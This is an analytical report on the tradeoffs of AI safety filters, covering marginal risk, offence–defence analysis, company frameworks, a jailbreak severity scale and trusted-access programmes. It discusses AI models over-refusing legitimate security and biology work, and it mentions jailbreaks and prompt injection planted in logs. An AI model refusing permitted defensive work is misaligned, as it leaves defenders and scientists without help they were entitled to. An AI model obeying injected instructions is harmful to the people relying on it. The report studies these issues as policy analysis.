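| Offence–defence analysis | Yes, if the harm falls on defenders | Poorly | Only as "attackers" and "defenders" | Sometimes, on which side gains |
| Company thresholds | Mostly no | Partly, through safety margins | No | Yes, if the threshold is precise |

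### Risk tradeoff analysis

Graham and Wiener divide the work into three steps, which Wiener calls confront, compare and innovate.

To weigh a tradeoff, analysts list what each option would do to every risk it might change, including side benefits. The list could go on forever, since every effect has further effects. Wiener suggests tracing these effects only while learning more is likely to improve the decision enough to justify the added expense and delay.

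Analysts then compare the risks by how likely and how severe each harm is, how many people it affects, how uncertain the estimates are, what type of harm it is, when it happens and how fairly it is distributed. They aim to reduce the total risk, even if that means accepting a little more of the target risk. In his 1998 article, Wiener says the best policy has the largest gap between the target risk it removes and the countervailing risk it adds, after allowing for the cost of the analysis and of any mistakes. This rule excludes both ignoring side effects and following "do no harm", which would forbid airbags and most medicines.

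The last step is to look for an option that reduces both risks. A weaker airbag kills fewer children but also saves fewer adults. An airbag that adjusts to the passenger can be safer for both.

People often list risks without weighing them against each other. In *The low‐carbon risk society*, Sovacool (2024) identified 36 risk tradeoffs in solar power, electric cars and energy-saving work on homes. He acknowledges that he left out the climate risks of not adopting these technologies, as well as side benefits such as healthier homes. His list could help a designer, but it isn't enough to decide whether to install solar panels. Similarly, a list of harmless requests that an AI filter has blocked isn't enough to decide whether to use the filter.

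The method also has no formula for combining the factors. Two analysts could agree on every number and still disagree about how many delayed software repairs are as bad as one successful attack on a hospital, though they would at least know that this was where they disagreed.

### Asteroids and nuclear war

Few people have tried to weigh one global catastrophic risk against another. *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* (Baum, 2019) is a useful example. A nuclear explosion might deflect an asteroid on course to hit Earth, but a programme to prepare for this could affect the risk of nuclear war.

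Baum started with the benefit of nuclear explosives, counting only what they would add to other ways of deflecting an asteroid. They may be needed only for the largest asteroids and those discovered very late. Such collisions would be extremely destructive but are very rare.

He then considered how the programme might affect nuclear disarmament and the use of nuclear weapons in war, but could not establish even the direction of the effect. Nuclear weapons make a major war more destructive but may also deter countries from starting one, and it is unclear which effect is larger. A programme that helped countries keep their weapons could therefore raise or lower the overall risk from conflict.

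The study reached no firm conclusion. In a summary for GCRI, the research institute he directs, Baum says he thinks nuclear deflection would tend to increase total risk, but has low confidence in this. His follow-up, *Accounting for violent conflict risk in planetary defense decisions* (2021), adds that successful cooperation against asteroids could also be a model for dealing with other global risks, including war.

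The comparison is hard because the changes in risk can be too small to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear explosives cut the yearly chance of a catastrophic collision by one in ten million. An equal rise in the yearly chance of an equally bad war would cancel the gain. If the chance of such a war is 1% a year, that rise is a relative increase of only 0.001%, which no historian or political scientist could detect.

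Asteroid collisions are perhaps the best-quantified global catastrophic risk, and Baum still couldn't reach an answer. Analysts of AI safeguards usually have poor estimates of both the benefit and the harm. But Baum's way of measuring the benefit is useful even without numbers. For example, if countries would agree to talks and inspections anyway, supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction should count only the extra safety that threats of sabotage would provide.

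### Marginal risk

Analysts of AI misuse often do a narrower version of this comparison. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for judging how much danger an open-weight model adds:

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
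4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could build new defences.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When they checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. None of the six was enough to show that open models had increased the risk, though being incomplete did not make them wrong.

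The steps can give very different answers for different dangers. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They found that open models added considerably to the risk from fake sexual images of real people, because the models had made these much easier to produce and there was no good defence.

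Their judgement about software flaws is now out of date. In 2024 they knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find flaws automatically, but attackers now use open models in serious break-ins. They also explicitly assumed that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools, and that assumption is still important. A filter that blocks defenders more effectively than attackers undermines it, so a strict filter on one company's model could increase the marginal risk of another company's open model.

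Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks or count the downsides of not releasing it, and that it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. The method therefore omits most countervailing risks.

The choice of baseline can also hide a growing risk. If ten developers, one after another, each release a model that raises the existing risk by 10%, no single release looks alarming, but the risk ends up about 2.6 times its original level. Several AI companies already judge their own models partly against what competitors have released. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that this could weaken standards across the industry.

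### Differential technology development

Some of these difficulties matter less if the protection arrives before the danger. *Differential technology development*, a 2022 paper by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, argues that governments and funders should consider the order in which technologies appear, speeding up those that reduce risk and, where necessary, delaying those that increase it. A risk-reducing technology might make a dangerous one safer, protect people from it or replace it. The paper's main precedent is clean energy, which governments have deliberately advanced to replace fossil fuels.

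Anthropic's Project Glasswing applied the same idea to a single model, by letting software makers look for flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

The main strength of this approach is that planners don't need to know the exact probability of a disaster. If a vaccine factory would help against both natural outbreaks and biological attacks, it is worth building early whichever is more likely. Planners do need to predict what a technology will be used for and have some influence over when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible.

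The approach works less well for dual-use models. A model that finds software flaws is both a protective technology and a dangerous one, so a developer can't speed up one and delay the other. It can only choose who gets the model first. The approach also doesn't specify how long a delay should last, and it is easy to overlook the people a delayed technology would have helped in the meantime.

### Offence–defence analysis

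Another way to judge a dual-use technology is by whether it helps attackers or defenders more. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) divides a cyberattack into seven steps and studies what AI adds at each one. It then examines defensive work in a similar way and predicts which side will benefit more.

The answer can change as the tools improve. In a 2019 paper, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled conflicts in which both sides invest more. In their models of invasions and of attacks on software, growing investment helps attackers at first and defenders later.

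A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently with equally good tools. Defenders repair every flaw they find, so attackers can use only the flaws that they find and defenders miss:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |

When tools for finding flaws are weak, attackers and defenders rarely find the same ones, so improving the tools gives attackers more flaws to exploit. Once the tools are very good, defenders find nearly all the flaws.

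A filter can hinder attackers much more than defenders and still leave attackers with more flaws to use. Suppose there are 100 flaws, both sides can find 90% of them, and a filter reduces this to 60% for attackers and 80% for defenders. The number of flaws that attackers find and defenders miss rises from 9 to 12 (100 × 0.6 × 0.2), because defenders now miss 20 flaws instead of 10. If both sides had started at 10% and lost the same proportions, the number would have fallen from 9 to about 6.

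A filter that helps today could therefore do harm later, once defenders have become very good at finding and repairing flaws. They still seemed far from that point in May 2026, when only 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers had a patch. The example also assumes that everyone installs repairs immediately, so it overstates how strong defenders are.

Anthropic makes a less formal judgement of this kind when it decides what Fable's hacking filter should block. It prohibits some uses partly because they help attackers far more than they help defenders, though it accepts that defenders regularly need some of them, such as evading antivirus software. It allows many searches for security flaws because it thinks defenders generally gain more than attackers when someone finds a flaw and reports it responsibly.

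This approach counts harm to defenders, but defenders are a broad group. A filter could leave them better off overall, because banks have their own tools and trusted access, while making a small hospital with neither easier to attack. The approach also works less well in biology. A software maker can sometimes repair a flaw within days, but a new vaccine takes much longer, so many people could die before defenders could use their technology, even if it were better than the attackers'.

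### Company safety frameworks

AI companies mostly make these decisions through documents called safety frameworks. A typical framework names abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company would then need. If the safeguards aren't good enough, the company is supposed to pause.

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored them against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores are partly subjective, and one of the study's co-authors helped propose the standard it used. The scores also measure what companies have written, which may differ from what the companies do.

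The frameworks mostly treat each danger separately. They focus on categories chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and most companies score near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. All twelve companies score below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Without a stated limit, nobody can say how much harm from a safeguard would be too much to accept in order to stay within it.

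Harm done by safeguards doesn't fit easily into this structure. Stelling and colleagues' outline of good practice includes checking over time that a company's safeguards still work, but not checking whether they stop people from doing protective work. A biology filter could therefore count as a success for meeting a strict misuse threshold even if it slowed the response to natural outbreaks.

Outside proposals have a similar gap. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) suggests thresholds for eight kinds of risk, from weapons to discrimination. It recommends that developers consider how different abilities might combine, which is an improvement on treating each danger alone. Its definition of intolerable risk also includes unintended consequences of a chain of events, which could arguably cover a vaccine delayed by a safety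 filter. But none of the eight categories is about harm done by a safeguard.

Companies track some of the harm that their thresholds don't cover. Anthropic, for example, said in June that it would keep working to reduce false positives. But it described the harm they cause as frustration for users and did not estimate whether blocked requests had left anyone less safe.

The law may reinforce this imbalance. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation. If the framework covers only misuse, the state could fine a developer for a filter that is too weak but not for one that is too strict.

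### Anthropic's jailbreak severity scale

After the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a jailbreak, Anthropic proposed a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It outlined the criteria on 30 June and published a draft scale soon afterwards. The scale runs from CJS-0, which needs no urgent response, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

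Reviewers score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily could an attacker discover it?

The total determines the level. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find this flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would now be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

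The scale is therefore a form of marginal-risk analysis, and it would have been useful in June. Anthropic found that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, so the technique would probably have scored CJS-0. That score would have given officials a reason to question the suspension and Anthropic a reason not to rush out a classifier that blocked more harmless work. They might still have disagreed about the score, since Anthropic had done the testing.

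All four questions are about attackers, so the scale doesn't measure how much a repair would hinder defenders. Two jailbreaks could both score CJS-2 even if blocking one would affect hardly anyone and blocking the other would interfere with ordinary debugging for thousands of programmers. Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how to respond, but it would have no reason based on the scores to treat the two differently. Reviewers can raise a score if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and has asked for criticism, so it could still add a measure of each repair's side effects.

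### A worked example: a biology filter

A full comparison has to put both sides into the same units. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) suggests breaking a risk into scenarios and estimating three things for each, which are how often someone starts the sequence of events, how likely it is to succeed and how much harm would follow. The same approach can cover the harm a safeguard does. The numbers in this example are invented:

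| | Yearly chance | Effect of the filter | Deaths if it happens | Change in expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse averted | 1% chance that someone attempts an attack | Success is 5 percentage points less likely | 1 million | 500 fewer |
| Defence lost | 5% chance of a major outbreak | The death toll is 0.5% higher | 1 million | 250 more |

The filter saves 250 lives a year on balance if it makes outbreaks 0.5% worse. If it makes them 1% worse, the weaker defence leads to 500 more deaths a year, as many as the filter prevents. No study seems to have measured this percentage. Tests of refusals measure how often models turn scientists away, but not how many people die as a result.

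Even 1% would be a small effect. If an outbreak kills a million people evenly over a year, about 2,700 die each day. A vaccine that stopped the deaths immediately would save about 5,000 more people if it arrived two days sooner, roughly the 0.5% in the example. A delay of less than four days would be enough to cancel the filter's benefit. A filter could plausibly cause such a delay, but it might equally cause none, because scientists have other tools and trials and manufacturing take much of the time.

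The misuse figure is no more certain. If half of the attackers the filter would have stopped switch to an unfiltered open-weight model that works equally well for them, the filter's benefit falls from 500 lives to 250. But scientists can switch too, and if that halves the loss to defence, the filter still has a net benefit. An estimate will be biased if it includes switching by only one of the two groups.

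The calculation can also show which number is most worth investigating. Suppose experts think the filter is equally likely to make outbreaks 0.1% worse or 1.5% worse. The expected loss is then 400 lives a year, so the developer should keep the filter, for an average gain of 100 lives a year. If a study revealed the true figure, the developer could keep the filter if the figure was 0.1%, for a gain of 450, and remove it if the figure was 1.5%, for no gain. The average gain would rise to 225, so the study would be worth 125 lives a year. Wiener applies this kind of reasoning when he says to investigate a side effect only if the answer could improve the decision.

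Analysts can check some forecasts against events. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and no increase appears, its makers can look for the mistake. This works for ordinary cybercrime, which happens every day, but not for an attack estimated to have a 1% chance of being attempted each year. Several decades without an attempt would be unsurprising whether that estimate was right or ten times too high.

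The total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) criticises calculations of probability times impact partly because they contain unstated judgements about how much harm is acceptable, and to whom. In this example, the 500 lives saved might be spread around the world while most of the 250 lost are in countries with frequent outbreaks and few laboratories. Someone who cares about fairness could reject the filter for that reason, or insist that the developer give scientists in those countries access first.

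### Should extreme outcomes override the sums?

Some people think that a small chance of human extinction should count for more than any such total, because nobody could learn from the mistake and future generations would never exist. Raman and colleagues take the milder position that developers should leave generous safety margins and err on the side of safety when data are scarce.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the best-known objection to strong versions of this view. In its strictest form, the precautionary principle requires governments to regulate an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to cause significant harm. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that this would forbid everything, because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Applied to AI, the principle would rule out both a strict filter, which might delay a vaccine,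 and a weak one, which might help a terrorist. But Sunstein accepts that it makes sense to spend heavily to guard against a small chance of complete disaster, much as people buy insurance.

The biology example shows how much depends on such small chances. Suppose one in every 1,000 successful attacks would kill all eight billion people. The filter would then prevent another 4,000 expected deaths a year, eight times the original 500, and the lost defence would look trivial. If the chance is one in 100,000, the filter would prevent only 40 more. Nobody knows which chance is closer to the truth, so a precise-looking total would mostly reflect a guess about the worst case.

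Blocking help can also make extreme outcomes more likely. If one in 1,000 outbreaks threatened to kill everyone, and the help that the filter blocked would have saved humanity in 0.5% of those cases, the estimate of deaths caused by the filter would rise by 2,000 a year. The filter would then prevent about 4,500 deaths a year and cause 2,250, the same two-to-one ratio as before.

Extreme outcomes are therefore a reason to use the filter only if they are more likely to come from the attacks it prevents than from the outbreaks it makes worse. Toby Ord's estimates suggest they are, since he put the risk from natural pandemics over the next century at one in 10,000, and the risk from engineered ones at one in 30. But the filter wouldn't prevent every engineered pandemic, because some attackers would use other models or no AI at all. Scientists would need the best tools to respond to those attacks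 too.

The argument is much weaker for a policy that could itself cause a catastrophe, such as threatening to bomb data centres. Someone who supports airstrikes because even a small chance of extinction is unacceptable has to apply the same standard to the chance that a nuclear war would end civilisation.

A developer could combine the two approaches by setting a limit on the chance of an extreme outcome and then choosing the option within that limit that has the fewest expected deaths. The limit would have to include disasters that the safeguard makes worse. Otherwise the developer would always choose the strictest filter, no matter how many scientists it blocked.

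## Which measures lower one risk without raising another?

Making a filter stricter or looser reduces one risk but raises another. Graham and Wiener recommend looking for a "risk-superior move", which reduces both the target risk and the countervailing risk. Fable's retuned hacking filter came close to this, because it blocked fewer harmless requests and resisted attacks about as well as before.

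Four other designs might also qualify:

| Design | Earlier harm it addresses | Main cost | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted access | Filters block professional security and biology work | Vetting, monitoring and delay | Attackers who get hold of a vetted account |
| Screening DNA orders | Filters block vaccine research | Checks on some orders | Attacks that need no ordered DNA, including all hacking |
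| Local emergency model | Hosted models refuse to help during an incident | Equipment, preparation and often a weaker model | Defenders who did not prepare |
| Emergency access | Approval comes too late | Staff who can check identities at any hour | Emergencies that nobody has noticed yet |

Using a local model comes closest to lowering one risk without raising another, as long as capable open-weight models are public anyway. Trusted access could help far more people, but nobody has published the figures needed to judge it.

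### When trusted access reduces both risks

Suppose one filter applies to everyone and blocks 80% of attackers' requests and 20% of defenders'. The developer then introduces trusted access for vetted users and makes the public filter stricter, so that it blocks 95% of attackers' requests and 40% of defenders'. Vetted defenders would have only 5% of their requests blocked, but an attacker with a vetted account would have none blocked.

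Both risks fall if 75% of defenders' requests and 2% of attackers' requests come from vetted accounts. The share of defenders' requests blocked falls from 20% to about 14%, and the share of attackers' requests blocked rises from 80% to about 93%. But the share blocked rises above 20% for defenders if less than 57% of their requests come from vetted accounts, and falls below 80% for attackers if more than about 16% of theirs do.

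These numbers are invented, but they show that a scheme has to enrol most defenders as well as keep attackers out. Defenders without vetted accounts are worse off, because 40% of their requests are now blocked instead of 20%. This is a risk transfer in Graham and Wiener's terms.

### The cyber programmes

OpenAI announced a plan for tiered access in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). Its models' scores on practice hacking challenges had just risen from 27% to 76% in three months. By April 2026 the company was expanding a small pilot to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, TestingCatalog reported. In August it added two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026).

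Blue is for defensive work such as incident response and malware analysis. Individuals can apply if they are adults with a paid plan, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Red also allows penetration testing and exploit writing, and includes models specialised for hacking, but only organisations can apply. OpenAI gives no target for how long approval takes.

Blue doesn't loosen the filters on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, so Blue users have to choose between that model with ordinary filters and an older one with fewer refusals. OpenAI says it is working on extending Blue to its Astra models.

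Anthropic's entry tier does include its strongest models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, which the company introduced in October:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming and ranking flaws | Penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids |
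| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must provide registration details and declare that they have certain security controls. Applicants for Red Team Access must also prove that they do red-team work. An established testing firm can use an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw, while in-house teams need several kinds of evidence. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

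Some activities remain prohibited in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass data destruction. Both companies warn that their filters may still block some permitted work.

Approval can be quick. A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) says Claude blocked them in the morning and Anthropic approved them that afternoon. The programme was then in its early months and had only one level of access.

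OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after the July intrusion. By then Hugging Face had analysed the attack with GLM-5.2. Admission also doesn't loosen the filters on other companies' models, so a defender who relies on several developers has to apply to each.

### The biology programmes

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos with a biology filter adjusted for research and drug development, and with all other safeguards on. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by 1 September. Mythos 5.1 was then available only to selected US organisations, though Anthropic was working with the government to admit others, including some abroad.

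OpenAI has a smaller scheme in which its models give vetted researchers more detailed answers on dual-use biology but still refuse to help with weapons. It considers each applicant's biosafety, security and intended use. Applicants must request a form from their OpenAI account representative, which is easy for a large drug company but much harder for a university laboratory without one.

### Who gets left out

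A small hospital that qualifies for Anthropic's programme could still struggle to benefit from it. It can apply for Defense Access itself, but many small organisations hire an outside firm to handle security. That firm needs its own approval, then a separate one for client work, which takes about another week. People who work alone can't get Red Team Access, however skilled they are. A firm without accreditation or a similar credential can get it only if it has been registered for at least a year and employs at least two certified testers.

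Researchers in poorer countries face other barriers. Anthropic accepts national identity cards, so a foreign ID isn't a problem in itself, but its programmes require paid plans and started with American organisations. In August, Anthropic began offering subsidised subscriptions, initially 10,000, to scientists in university and nonprofit laboratories. The subsidy lowers the price but does not remove the biology filter, and the Nigerian researcher working on a Lassa vaccine would have needed both a cheaper subscription and the filter removed.

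The software developer Simon Willison argues that the Hugging Face episode is the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. But one episode is limited evidence for such a broad claim, especially since the victim had a good substitute.

### Who decides

The companies decide who counts as a defender. OpenAI considers, among other things, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which probably favours a famous security firm over a rural clinic. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A foreign electricity company might hesitate to apply for Specialized Access because it would have to tell Anthropic, and in effect the US government, how it tests its grid. The June suspension gave foreign users another reason to worry about depending on American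 approval.

Somebody has to make these decisions, and a developer can at least see how people use its model. Anthropic already relies partly on outside judgements by accepting professional certifications and accreditations. An independent appeals process would address more of the problem, but would require more staff and slow decisions.

### Stolen and misused accounts

Vetting creates a small number of accounts that are especially valuable to attackers. In April, for example, outsiders used information from a data breach to get into Mythos Preview. Checking a photo ID also doesn't stop an approved employee from later misusing the model.

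Both companies have therefore tightened their security rules. OpenAI turns off password sign-in for individuals in the programme. Anthropic requires organisations to replace their API keys, the codes that let software use a model, at least every seven days. If a key is stolen at a random moment and nobody notices, it keeps working for about three and a half days on average. From 15 December, Anthropic will no longer allow these keys for Defense Access. With some exceptions, participants must also let Anthropic keep records of their use so that it can look for abuse.

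These precautions can hurt defenders too. Someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may never get back into an OpenAI account. On Anthropic's developer platform, an organisation that exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users loses access in every workspace until it removes someone, so a team that hurriedly adds colleagues during an attack could lock itself out.

### What the companies have measured

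There is little evidence on whether trusted access works. Project Glasswing, which also selected its members, found many real flaws, but that does not show whether an open application process reaches the right people. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published the share of applicants it rejects, how often its filters still block vetted users, or how many vetted accounts have been misused. TestingCatalog's report of thousands of defenders indicates the size of OpenAI's programme but does not measure its effect on security.

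The companies could fairly easily record how many blocked defenders apply, how long each waits, and how often the filter blocks the same kind of work before and after approval. With those figures, they could answer most of the questions in the example above, although they would still be uncertain how many attackers go undetected.

### Screening DNA orders

Developers could worry less about what people ask if attackers had trouble acting on the answers. Someone who wants to build a virus from scratch usually has to buy synthetic DNA. Many suppliers compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and investigate the customer if they find a match. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, has promoted this screening since 2009.

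Screening DNA orders affects far fewer legitimate users than a filter on an AI model does. A student who asks how a virus spreads never orders DNA, and most scientists who do order it want harmless sequences.

Better screening of DNA orders could also allow looser AI filters. Suppose a filter lets through 10% of dangerous requests, and suppliers miss 50% of the resulting orders. About 5% of attempts get past both. If suppliers missed only 10%, the filter could let through 50% of the requests and the total would still be 5%. This assumes that attackers have to order DNA and that those who beat the filter are no better than others at evading suppliers, though a skilled attacker might well be good at both.

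Screening of DNA orders is not yet reliable enough. In a test reported in 2024, Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT used simple tricks to order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins that seemed most likely to work. Suppliers can improve their screening, but they have to keep doing so as design tools improve.

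An attacker might avoid DNA screening by using a supplier that doesn't screen, making DNA on a laboratory machine, or taking a pathogen from nature or a freezer. Strict screening can also delay vaccine research, because a scientist working on Lassa fever may need the same sequences that suppliers look for. Suppliers have to check such customers quickly to avoid these delays.

Computer security has no comparable step, since an attacker can go from a model's answer to a real break-in without buying anything unusual.

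### Keeping a model for emergencies

If defenders follow Hugging Face's advice and keep a tested model on their own machines, no outside company can refuse their requests or suspend their account. This doesn't help attackers, who can already download the same model.

The main drawback is the preparation required. In the comments under Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader worried that smaller organisations would need a server with eight top-end chips. Another replied that four small desktop AI machines could run GLM-5.2 well enough to investigate an attack. Neither commenter described a test, and a small hospital would also need someone who knew how to use the system. Several hospitals could share a system, or a national cybersecurity agency could run one for them.

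A model with few safeguards also needs careful handling when it reads logs, because an intruder chooses much of what ends up in them and could plant a prompt injection there. A team can reduce this danger by giving the model copies of the logs but no internet access or control over other systems.

This design depends on somebody continuing to publish capable models, and American organisations in sensitive industries may have to avoid the Chinese ones.

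### Fast access in an emergency

Most defenders will not apply for trusted access or set up their own model until something goes wrong. Anthropic aims to approve Defense Access in two days and has published no faster target for organisations under attack. At Hugging Face, a two-day wait would have taken up most of the time between detecting the intrusion and publishing the first account of it. Customers who use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days after approval.

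OpenAI showed that a developer can move faster. On 20 July it identified Hugging Face as the victim of OpenAI's own models, and the next day it announced that it had brought the company into its programme. This case was unusually easy because OpenAI had no doubt that the emergency was real.

Other requests would be harder to check, since attackers already pretend to be defenders and could easily invent an emergency. An AI developer could let a national cybersecurity or health agency vouch for an organisation, grant it access for a few days, and review the records later. The US Food and Drug Administration does something similar when a patient urgently needs an unapproved drug. The doctor can get permission by telephone and send the paperwork afterwards. The AI developer would need staff on call at all hours, and some attackers would probably still get through.

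Emergency access could address refusals like those reported at the CDC, though it can't speed up a vaccine trial or help before anyone has recognised an outbreak. Developers could start checking identities before the next outbreak. The World Health Organization has 194 member states, so vetting one public health agency in each would be manageable.
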